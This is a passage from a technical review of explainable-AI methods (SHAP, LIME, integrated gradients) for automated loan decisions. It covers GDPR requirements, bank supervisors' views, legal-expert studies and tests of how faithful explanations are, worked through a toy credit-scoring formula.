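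SHAP ranks first everywhere, mostly because of its two contested scores of 5 for faithfulness. Below it, the ranking for Article 86 is fragile. Anchors is about 0.01 ahead of three other methods, and one more point for CEM on the criterion of omitting nothing that matters would move it to second. The rankings held when the researchers raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the 1–5 scores, which are more doubtful.

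The paper acknowledges that its scores are expert judgements, meaningful only in comparison with the other nine methods, and that a high score doesn't prove compliance. It sets no threshold score at which a method is good enough for a court.

Dividing by 5 also gives a score of 0.2 to a method that fails completely on every property. And strengths can offset failures, as in Liao and colleagues' weighted sum. Anchors therefore ranks second under Article 86 despite having the lowest possible score on stability, which the researchers classify as mandatory there.

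The ranking also leaves out part of what Article 86 requires. The lender must tell the applicant what role the AI system played in the procedure, for example whether a loan officer could overrule it. None of the ten methods can supply that information, because it is about the lender, not the model.

### What bank supervisors would accept

Financial supervisors worry that a bank will lose money, or treat customers unlawfully, by relying on a model that nobody there understands. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed rules on managing this risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Few of the rules mention explainability, but it is implicit in most of them. Senior managers must understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers must document a model's theory, assumptions and logic, and independent staff must judge whether the model is conceptually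 sound.

Those rules suit a model like the loan formula, but nobody can conclusively trace a deep neural network's output back to particular inputs. Large language models can also give different answers to the same question, and a bank that buys one usually doesn't know what data its developer used. Some models update themselves as new data arrive, so it is unclear when the bank has to follow the procedure for changing a model.

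Supervisors apply stricter checks to riskier models, and opacity can make a model riskier. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, explanations therefore matter most for the models that are hardest to explain. Buying a model from another company makes it harder to explain. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, half said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from outside suppliers. The American and Japanese rules let banks adapt their checks when a supplier withholds information, but under the Emirati rules a bought model is unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it.

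Explanation methods don't solve the problem, according to the paper, because they have five faults:

- The explanation may not match what the model did.
- A small change to the input can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation that holds for some cases may not hold for a wider population.
- No universally accepted measure exists for whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

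One suggestion is that banks may need several explanation methods at once. This helps when the methods fail in different ways, but if they all fail on the same inputs, their agreement only makes the bank more confident in a mistake.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow opaque models under certain conditions. They suggest that a bank should first justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing how both perform in very different scenarios. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better and falls only a little short on explainability, the supervisor could allow it with safeguards such as frequent stability tests, continuous monitoring, better control of data, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. For the most consequential uses, the bank should be ready to withdraw the model quickly when faults appear.

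Supervisors are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital, the funds a bank must have to absorb losses, because a bank benefits if the model makes its loans look safe. They could limit opaque models to certain kinds of risk, or set a stricter floor for the capital required, whatever the model calculates.

This trade-off is sensible for the safety of banks, since frequent testing may well catch more faults than a doubtful explanation would, but it does very little for a refused applicant. A circuit breaker doesn't give her a reason for the refusal, and a supervisor's waiver would not release the lender from the GDPR. The paper acknowledges that the rules it reviewed don't explicitly cover a firm's duties to its customers, and that they should.

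### Legal experts judge sample explanations

One way to check whether explanation methods satisfy the GDPR is to show their output to lawyers who know the regulation well. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about thirty experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire. The researchers also held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

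The experts played the part of an in-house legal adviser at a bank that had refused someone a loan. The bank was imaginary, but its model was real. The researchers had trained it on German credit data, and it was right about 81.5% of the time. They showed each expert a SHAP chart of which inputs mattered across the whole model, and two of three explanations for a single refusal:

- a SHAP chart for the applicant
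- a table from DiCE with two altered applications that the model would have approved
- a pair of rules from a method called LORE, one giving the grounds for refusal and the other the conditions for approval

Each expert saw these for two applicants the model had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legality were mixed, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help the applicant exercise her rights, and the Court of Justice reasoned the same way. Their answers differed little between the correct refusal and the mistaken one. That may reflect the small sample, but it would be worrying if experts found explanations of mistaken decisions as acceptable as explanations of sound ones.

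The study's results can't be used to rank the methods, since only four experts saw the LORE rules and six saw the DiCE table. The study also assumed that the bank was honest and the explanations truthful, which the Dun & Bradstreet case shows can't be taken for granted. No customers took part, so lawyers had to estimate what an average customer would understand. Still, if specialists in data protection struggle with a SHAP chart, most loan applicants probably will too.

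### A "regulatory fiction"?

Górski has called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and much of the evidence supports that view. A 2024 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, covered data protection, product safety and liability, and company directors' duties. It concluded that each area of law needs explanations with different properties, and that current methods don't fully provide them. The biggest gaps were in correctness and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation.

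Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, are more hopeful. They studied a system under development that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, so that coordinators can decide whom to move when beds run out. A coordinator who can see what a prediction is based on can question it more easily, which is the kind of human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to ensure. They add that the Act places duties on providers and deployers but does little to address the needs of users such as these coordinators, so researchers who know those needs could influence how companies comply. But they think companies will need technical standards, risk management and legal assessment as well as explanation methods to meet the Act's requirements.

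The two positions are closer than they sound, because Hummel and colleagues don't claim that installing an explanation method makes a system lawful. If "fiction" refers to that claim, the criticism is fair. A SHAP chart attached to a refusal letter could easily fail the Court's test of intelligibility even if every number in it were right.

The charge is much weaker against explanations that are simple to state and check, such as the lender's sentence about a debt of €20,000, which a data protection authority can test on the model. Such an explanation can satisfy at least part of what the Court of Justice asked for, although an applicant who knows how to get a different decision may still be unable to contest the one she got.

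## Methods that score the importance of inputs

SHAP came first for every article in Sovrano and colleagues' ranking. Like LIME and the gradient methods used on neural networks, it is a feature attribution method. These methods all produce similar-looking bar charts or heat maps, but the scores they give to inputs can mean quite different things.

### Three ways to divide up a refusal

The refused applicant scored −5, and the average applicant scores 25. An attribution that uses the average applicant as its baseline divides the difference of −30 among income, debt and the missed payment.

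One simple method resets each input in turn to the average applicant's value and leaves the others unchanged. Raising the applicant's income from 30 to 40 lifts her score from −5 to 5, so income gets an importance score of −10. Removing the missed payment also lifts her score to 5, so the missed payment gets −10 too. Cutting her debt from 25 to 15 lifts her score to 15, because the missed payment stops counting as well, so debt gets −20. These add up to −40, which overstates the gap between her score and the average applicant's by 10 points because the method counts the missed payment twice.

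A gradient method uses the slope of the score at the applicant's own position. There, another €1,000 of income adds 1 point, another €1,000 of debt takes off 1, and another missed payment takes off 10. Multiplying each slope by her difference from the average gives:

- Income: 1 × (30 − 40) = −10
- Debt: −1 × (25 − 15) = −10
- Missed payment: −10 × (1 − 0) = −10

These add up to −30, but the slope at a debt of 25 doesn't reflect the threshold at 20. The method therefore attributes none of the missed payment's effect to debt, even though the debt is what made the missed payment matter.

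SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from changing the average applicant's inputs to the refused applicant's, one at a time, and recording how much the score changes at each step. Changing income lowers the score by 10 points whenever it happens. If debt changes before the missed payment, each lowers the score by 10. If the missed payment changes first, it has no effect because debt is still 15, and changing debt then lowers the score by 20. Each case covers three of the six possible orders, so the average effect is −15 for debt and −5 for the missed payment.

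| Method | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting one input at a time | −10 | −20 | −10 | −40 |
| Gradient times difference | −10 | −10 | −10 | −30 |
| Shapley values | −10 | −15 | −5 | −30 |

The methods disagree only because debt and missed payments interact. The applicant loses the 10 points only when a high debt and a missed payment occur together, and the formula doesn't determine which of them is responsible. Resetting attributes the full loss to each, the gradient attributes it to the missed payment, and Shapley values divide it equally between the two. If missed payments counted regardless of debt, all three methods would give −10, −10 and −10.

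### The guarantees behind SHAP

Lloyd Shapley devised his values in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. For a model with *n* inputs, the value of input *i* is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values. The bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. For the missed payment, the bracket is 0 when *S* is empty or contains only income. It is −10 when *S* contains only debt (a sixth of the orders) or both income and debt (a third). The missed payment's score is therefore −10/6 − 10/3 = −5.

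Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and listed three properties that such scores should have:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores and a starting value add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall.

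Their theorem is that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) reports that the original paper lacked a proof of uniqueness and supplies one.

The theorem applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be unknown. The loan calculation used the average applicant's values for unknown inputs. Lundberg and Lee instead defined SHAP using the model's average output over cases that share the known inputs, though they often approximated this average by treating the inputs as independent.

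The choice of definition matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose that every applicant with a debt of 25 had exactly one missed payment and nobody else had any. Either fact could then be inferred from the other, so Lundberg and Lee's definition would give the two inputs equal scores, whereas the loan calculation gave −15 for debt and −5 for the missed payment. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore consider a Shapley value underdetermined unless the researcher states which definition produced it.

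Exact values can also take a lot of computation. The loan formula has three inputs and therefore eight combinations to evaluate, but a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion. Fast exact methods exist for models built from decision trees. For most others, SHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

### LIME's simple formula for one case

LIME is slightly older. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating a black box near a single case with a formula simple enough to read. The procedure has five steps:

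1. Choose units that people understand, such as the words of a text or patches of a photograph.
2. Make many variants of the case by removing units at random.
3. Run the model on each variant.
4. Give more weight to variants that resemble the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few units. Its coefficients are the scores.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

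$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly *g* imitates the black box *f* under the weights *π<sub>x</sub>*, and the second penalises complexity.

The weights, which the applicant will never see, have a large effect on the scores in the loan example, including debt's. Suppose "removing" an input means substituting the average applicant's value, and LIME's formula may use all three inputs. If only the variants closest to the applicant count, LIME gives −10, −20 and −10, the same as resetting one input at a time. If all eight variants count equally, it gives −10, −15 and −5, which are the Shapley values. However, the fitted formula then predicts a score of −2.5 for the applicant instead of −5, so it lacks local accuracy.

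Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make LIME's regression return exact Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's procedure with those weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits of LIME. Scoring patches of a photograph can't explain why a model labels sepia pictures "retro", because the colour covers the whole picture. If the model's behaviour is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully. LIME can at least estimate how well its formula fits the sampled variants, and a developer can report that estimate with the scores.

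### Following the gradient along a path

Gradients are quick to compute for neural networks, but they measure the slope at a single point, so they can miss an input's effect entirely. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the input no importance, even though it produced the whole rise.

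Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the case *x*. For image models the baseline might be a black picture. The score of input *i* is:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As *α* goes from 0 to 1, every input moves steadily from its baseline value to its actual value. If the function has no sudden jumps, the scores add up to the change in its output from the baseline values to the actual ones.

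The loan formula has a jump at a debt of 20. If a very steep slope replaces the jump, integrated gradients give −10, −15 and −5, matching the Shapley values. They match only because 20 is halfway between the two applicants' debts. If missed payments started to count above a debt of 18, integrated gradients would give debt −13 and the missed payment −7, while the Shapley values would stay the same.

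Sundararajan and colleagues describe a simpler disagreement between two methods. A function returns the smaller of two inputs, which change from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between those points. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the output without the other. They call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

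### When methods disagree

Such disagreements are common in practice, according to a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey describe. The study compared six attribution methods on four tasks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

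Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method can have every property on a short list of reasonable ones, so better engineering can't remove all the conflicts between these properties. Earlier, Slack and colleagues showed that someone could deliberately exploit LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on artificial inputs, so a model that discriminates against real people can behave well on the artificial inputs and make its explanations look harmless.

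In much of the later work, researchers try to make the assumptions behind a score explicit. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that disagreement between methods is informative about the model only if they share those assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting a method's assumptions. Other researchers have tried to prevent the trick that Slack and colleagues demonstrated by testing models only on realistic inputs, but this usually requires another model to generate the inputs, and that model must be validated too.

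Sarpong and Commey's account fits the loan example, where none of the three methods was wrong. It is less useful to a lender that must put one set of numbers in a letter. A lender that is free to choose the method can make the missed payment look twice or half as important without stating anything false.

### Accurate models that give different reasons

The same method can also give different explanations for different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained five types of model on each of 24 public datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields. Four types were built from decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. Their average accuracies were close, between 79.2% and 82.7%.

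The study used only the roughly 68% of test cases where all five models made the same prediction. It ranked the inputs by SHAP score for each model and compared the rankings in pairs. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models, but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models differed in their top three inputs, which are the ones people would look at first. In a dataset from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, two models both rated some defendants high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions according to one model's scores and age according to the other's. On a dataset about income, sex was among the top three inputs for logistic regression but not for a tree-based model, so an auditor might suspect discrimination in the first model and overlook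 the second.

The SHAP scores still correctly describe the lender's formula. Suppose a second lender ignores missed payments and approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 10. It also refuses the applicant and approves the average applicant, but its Shapley values are −10, −10 and 0. These scores correctly describe the second formula, but it would be a mistake to treat either set as the reason why the applicant is a bad risk.

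Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of model rather than to chance in training. In a further test on 20 datasets, retraining XGBoost, a tree-based model, with a different random seed left its rankings unchanged, while XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed substantially in 61.9% of comparisons. But XGBoost's default settings use almost no randomness, so the unchanged rankings are probably unsurprising. Neural networks of the same type disagreed in 34.4% of comparisons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) likewise found that networks predicting the same class can differ in their attributions, especially if training started from different random weights.

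The SHAP calculation may also explain some of the gap, because the study used an exact procedure for the trees and a sampling one for logistic regression. When it repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap in average correlation between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP. LIME's linear approximations may have hidden real differences, but such a large drop means that the gap depends partly on the explanation method.

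Thackshanaramana suggests checking each explanation against several models that make the same prediction. If their rankings of the inputs have an average correlation above 0.7, the explanation is probably stable. If the correlation is below 0.5, nobody should present one model's explanation as definitive. The study set and tested these thresholds on the same datasets. Still, a lender choosing between models could easily run this check to see which refusals have reasons that depend on the model it picks.

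### Credit for an input that changes nothing

A group led by Joao Marques-Silva has a more basic objection, which applies even to exact SHAP scores for a single model. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a small decision tree in which an irrelevant input got the largest score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) collects the group's later evidence, including an example small enough to check by hand.

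The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the top row, which is the case to explain, the first input's value guarantees an output of 1 whatever the second input is. Létoffé and colleagues call an input *relevant* if it belongs to some smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the output (an "abductive explanation"). Only the first input is relevant here.

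SHAP starts from the average of the four outputs, 0.75. If only the first input is known, the average becomes 1. If only the second is known, it becomes 1.25, halfway between 1 and 1.5. With both known, the output is 1.

The first input therefore adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, so its SHAP score is 0. The second input adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is 0.25. SHAP thus gives all the credit to the input that changes nothing and none to the input that determines the output. *Null importance* (2026) argues more generally that a Shapley value of zero doesn't mean an input contributed nothing, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

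This example is hard to reconcile with the full marks that Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP for naming only inputs that matter and omitting none that do. Létoffé and colleagues also construct examples in which a small change in the input can change the output only a little, so the problem is not limited to models with a few discrete outputs.

One could object that relevance and SHAP scores measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that people will take a SHAP score of zero to mean that the input is unimportant, and that earlier work on Shapley values encouraged this reading. This is a fair criticism of how people present the scores, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

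Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but setting *v(S)* to 1 if the inputs in *S* guarantee the output and to 0 if they don't. In their example, the first input then scores 1 and the second 0. They compared these corrected scores with ordinary SHAP scores on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few inputs. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about irises to 0 on images of handwritten digits, and was below 0.5 on eight of the eleven datasets. The paper's conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the irises, but the two kinds of score clearly aren't interchangeable.

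For the refused loan, the corrected scores are one half each for income and debt and zero for the missed payment. An income of 30 with a debt of 25 leads to refusal regardless of payment history. The ordinary score of −5 for the missed payment obscures this. But the correction discards information about size, so it suits a yes-or-no decision better than a numerical output. If the lender asks what guaranteed a score of exactly −5, all three inputs are necessary and each gets a corrected score of one third.

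### How defenders reply

Defenders can reply that an exact Shapley value answers a well-defined question, even if it isn't the one Marques-Silva's group asks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), though critical of the method, states the usual question as why the model gave this output instead of its average output. It adds that there may be no actual case with the average output, so nobody may have expected it. The two-input model has an average output of 0.75, for example, but none of its four rows gives that value.

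Several papers therefore treat the baseline as part of the question an explanation answers. *The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends that the person who wants the explanation choose the comparison deliberately instead of leaving it to the software. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) compares three ways of choosing reference cases and considers each right for a different question. Sarpong and Commey consider it correct for scores to depend on the baseline, unless researchers don't report which baseline they used or present the resulting scores as the only correct ones.

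*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) applies this idea to a refused loan. The lender can choose a baseline that matches the applicant on everything she can't change, so that only the things she can change receive a score. If her income and her missed payment are fixed, a suitable baseline is her colleague with the same income, one missed payment and a debt of 20. Debt then gets the whole difference of −15, which is much more useful to her than the comparison with the average applicant. According to the paper, however, choosing and interpreting a baseline takes extra effort, and sometimes no choice is compelling.

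Even when the baseline is chosen deliberately, an irrelevant input can still get the highest score. In the two-input example, comparing the case with the row of two zeros gives the first input 0.5 and the second, irrelevant input 1. The defence shows that the scores have a meaning, but the person receiving them also needs to know what they mean.

Better evidence for these methods is that they are useful for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a feature it might be using rose from 12 to 25. The study had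 no control group, so some students may have noticed the snow because they were looking for a second time.

Another experiment with LIME used a program that classified texts as Christian or atheist. It was right 94% of the time on texts from the newsgroups it had learned from, but only 57.3% of the time on new web pages, because it relied on clues such as email headers. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations and marked words that the program should ignore. After three rounds, the retrained versions did much better on the new pages, and each had taken under 11 minutes of work in total.

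An importance score doesn't have to be exactly right to help a developer find a model's errors. If the scores highlight snow, the developer can test the model on a husky in the snow, and a misleading score wastes only a few minutes. A loan applicant can't run the lender's model, so she has to accept the scores without testing them.

### How the scores do on the four criteria

Feature attribution can be communicatively effective for developers, at least when a model has an obvious fault, but it works badly for the refused applicant. A chart with −15 beside "debt" suggests that reducing her debt to the average would raise her score by 15, when it would raise it by 20. Sarpong and Commey found similar misreadings even in published research. The chart also doesn't show that a debt of 20 would have been low enough.

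Exact Shapley values can be sufficiently accurate if they come with the baseline, the treatment of unknown inputs and the output they explain. Without these details, readers cannot tell what the values should match. Estimated values also need a margin of error, and LIME scores need a measure of fit. Even then, the scores are accurate only about each input's share of a difference in output, so a lender that wants to name the inputs that guaranteed a refusal needs another method.

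The scores don't meet the criterion of sufficient truth by themselves, because they describe the model rather than the world. The scores for another, equally accurate model may yield different reasons. The lender can truthfully say that its formula took off points for debt, but the scores aren't enough evidence to say that debt makes the applicant unlikely to repay.

These studies provide little evidence about epistemic satisfaction. A chart whose bars add up exactly to the score looks complete and could easily lead an applicant to stop searching too early. In the husky experiment, a good explanation instead gave most of the students a reason to distrust the classifier.

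## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Three attribution methods gave three different sets of scores for the same refusal. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure how faithful each set is to the model, but these measures often rank the same explanations differently. A lender who wants to keep the most faithful set therefore has to choose a measure first.

### Evaluation with and without people

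Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers mostly relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They distinguished three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** experts use the explanations in their real work. Loan officers might assess real applications, for example, while the researcher counts the errors they catch.
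- **Human-grounded:** lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation, or saying what would have to change for the output to be different.
- **Functionally grounded:** a computer calculates some formal stand-in for quality, without any people.

Testing explanations on real tasks gives the best evidence that they help, but it is slow and expensive. Automatic measures are cheaper, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think such a measure is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated its proxy for explanation quality. They also accept automatic measures for immature methods, or where experiments with people would be unethical.

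Faithfulness is a somewhat special case because people are poor judges of it. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who sees an absurd heat map can't tell whether the map or the model is wrong. Automatic tests therefore make sense here, as long as they are treated only as tests of faithfulness. Speith and Langer (2023) note in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a faithful explanation may still leave its recipient without any understanding of the system.

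### Infidelity and the refused loan

An attribution can be read as a prediction of what will happen to the output if certain inputs change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this into a measure called infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the case, *φ* holds the scores per unit of input, and *I* is a change to the inputs. The first term is the effect the scores predict for that change, and the square bracket is the actual effect. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them over the changes the tester chooses, so lower is better.

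The scores for the refused loan are already in points, so the predicted effect of resetting some inputs to the average applicant's values is the sum of those inputs' scores.

| Inputs reset | Actual contribution | One at a time | Gradient times difference | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −20 | −20 | −10 | −15 |
| Debt and missed payment | −20 | −30 | −20 | −20 |
| Infidelity over all seven combinations | | 28.6 | 28.6 | 14.3 |

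If the tester resets debt alone, the one-at-a-time method predicts the effect exactly. The Shapley values are off by 5, a squared error of 25, and the gradient scores are off by 10, a squared error of 100.

Resetting the missed payment as well doesn't change the applicant's score any further. The Shapley and gradient scores are now exact, while the one-at-a-time method predicts −30 and goes from most accurate to least accurate.

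Averaging over all seven combinations of inputs puts Shapley values first, but giving each combination equal weight is also a choice. With equal weights, the scores with the lowest infidelity are −10 for income, −16.7 for debt and −6.7 for the missed payment. Their infidelity is 9.5, lower than that of all three methods, even though they add up to −33.3 and the real difference is −30.

Yeh and colleagues proved that this dependence on the test is general. Scores from removing each input alone are optimal when the tester removes one input at a time, the gradient is optimal when the changes are tiny, and Shapley values are optimal when the tester removes combinations of inputs with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which explanation method scores best.

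The measure can still identify a bad explanation, but it is much less useful for choosing between defensible ones. If someone blamed income for all 30 points, infidelity over the seven combinations would be 200, far worse than the score for any of the three methods.

### Deleting inputs in order of importance

The most popular tests for image models are deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, a computer replaces the most important input (according to the explanation) with some neutral value, then the two most important, and so on, recording the model's support for its original output each time. In an insertion test, it starts with every input replaced and restores them in the same order. With *d* inputs, the scores are roughly the areas under the two curves:

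$$\text{Deletion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}s\bigl(x^{\setminus S_k}\bigr)\qquad\text{Insertion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}s\bigl(x^{S_k}\bigr)$$

*S<sub>k</sub>* is the set of the *k* most important inputs, and *s* is the model's support for the original output. The superscripts mean "with these inputs replaced" and "with only these inputs kept". A faithful explanation should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

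Both tests use only the order in which an explanation ranks the inputs. Shapley values and the one-at-a-time method both rank debt first, so a deletion test would reset debt first for either and would not check whether its score should be −15 or −20. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) favors tests of order because some of the alternatives assume that the output changes in proportion to the scores.

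The result also depends on the neutral value that replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using the same neural network. They replaced pixels with noise, with a single value such as zero or the average, or with shuffled parts of the same image. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement.

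They also proved that the tests can disagree even on a linear model. Suppose a model computes 2*a* + *b*, and a case has *a* = 1 and *b* = 10. Setting *a* to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting *b* to zero lowers it by 10, so *b* matters more under the zero test. But adding noise to *a* changes the output twice as much as adding the same noise to *b*, so *a* matters more under the noise test. Integrated gradients is among the best methods under the zero test, while the plain gradient is best under the noise test.

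Deleting inputs creates unrealistic data. If a tester resets an applicant's age but not her years of employment, the model may have to score a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Its score may change because the input is strange, in which case the change is weak evidence of how much age mattered for the real applicant.

Insertion at first seemed more reliable to Picard and colleagues because its ranking of methods barely changed when they changed the replacement. But an insertion test starts from an image made entirely of the replacement, and 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's training data. The stable ranking may therefore only show which methods most quickly produce images that resemble the training data. The network should also assign equal probability to every class when the image is fully replaced, but with most replacements it assigned a high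 probability to one class.

None of the tested replacements removed information well while keeping the images realistic. A newly designed one, an artificial image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

A 2019 procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with unfamiliar inputs by replacing the supposedly important inputs throughout the dataset and training a new model on the result. But the test then measures the new model instead of the original. Katakam (2026) used ROAR in *AGOP-IxG* to compare five attribution methods on public datasets about incomes and credit card defaults. On each dataset, the methods' areas under the accuracy curve were within 0.01 of each other. On the income data, removing the top 5–10% of inputs slightly raised accuracy for four of the methods, from 81.5% to about 82%. Katakam suggests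 that the retrained models switched to correlated inputs.

Researchers can also fool such tests on purpose. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), Poppi and colleagues built a "bizarrely incorrect" attribution called Fake-CAM that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics.

### Stability, sparsity and random weights

Some automatic tests measure other properties that people hope will accompany faithfulness. Local Lipschitz stability is the largest change in an explanation relative to the change in the input that caused it, within some small distance *r* of the case:

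$$\text{SENS}=\sup_{\|\delta\|\le r}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

A low value means high stability, but a faithful explanation can get a very high value if the formula has a jump. For an applicant with an income of 25, one missed payment and a debt of exactly 20, one more euro of debt changes the Shapley values of debt and the missed payment by about 5 points each. With debt measured in thousands of euros, the ratio is about 7,000.

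An explanation that never changes scores a perfect zero on this measure, so Yeh and colleagues don't recommend minimising the measure alone. They found that moderate averaging of an explanation over nearby inputs usually made it more stable and lowered its infidelity. That seems reasonable for a neural network with a noisy gradient, but averaging would blur a real threshold like the one at a debt of 20.

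Sparsity is how few inputs an explanation uses, for instance the share of inputs with a score of zero:

$$\text{Sparsity}=1-\frac{\#\{i:\phi_i\neq 0\}}{d}$$

The Shapley values for the refusal have a sparsity of 0, and an explanation that names only debt has a sparsity of two thirds. An explanation that names only the missed payment would also have a sparsity of two thirds, because sparsity doesn't depend on the model.

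Weight randomisation checks whether an explanation depends on the model. The tester computes an explanation, replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, computes the explanation again and compares the two, for example by rank correlation. If the two explanations are nearly the same, they can't reflect much of what the model learned. Picard and colleagues credit these checks, which date from 2018, with identifying attribution methods that depended only on the input image. In a related check, the tester trains the model on randomly assigned labels.

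These checks were an important correction because researchers had mostly judged heat maps by eye. The checks can rule out a method, but they can't show that it is faithful. A method that generated new random numbers each time would pass because its output would always change.

### Benchmarks with known answers

None of these tests can compare an explanation with the true attributions, because nobody knows what those are for a real model. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that the usual metrics therefore give only a rough idea of how a method compares with others. Researchers have tried to get around this by inventing tasks for which they know the true attributions.

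Such an answer may describe the data or the model. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the inputs that determine the label from those that influence the model's prediction. Faithfulness concerns only the inputs that influence the prediction.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' framework extends FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. With FunnyBirds, a researcher removes the wings, runs the model again and records the change in its output as the wings' true importance. Because the birds are artificial, removing a part doesn't leave an unnatural hole in the image. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply the same idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and they report significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested.

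This solves the problem of unrealistic inputs, but the answer key favors explanations that reset one input at a time, because removing one part at a time is the same calculation. For the refused loan, the answer key would be −10, −20 and −10, so the Shapley values would be scored as wrong.

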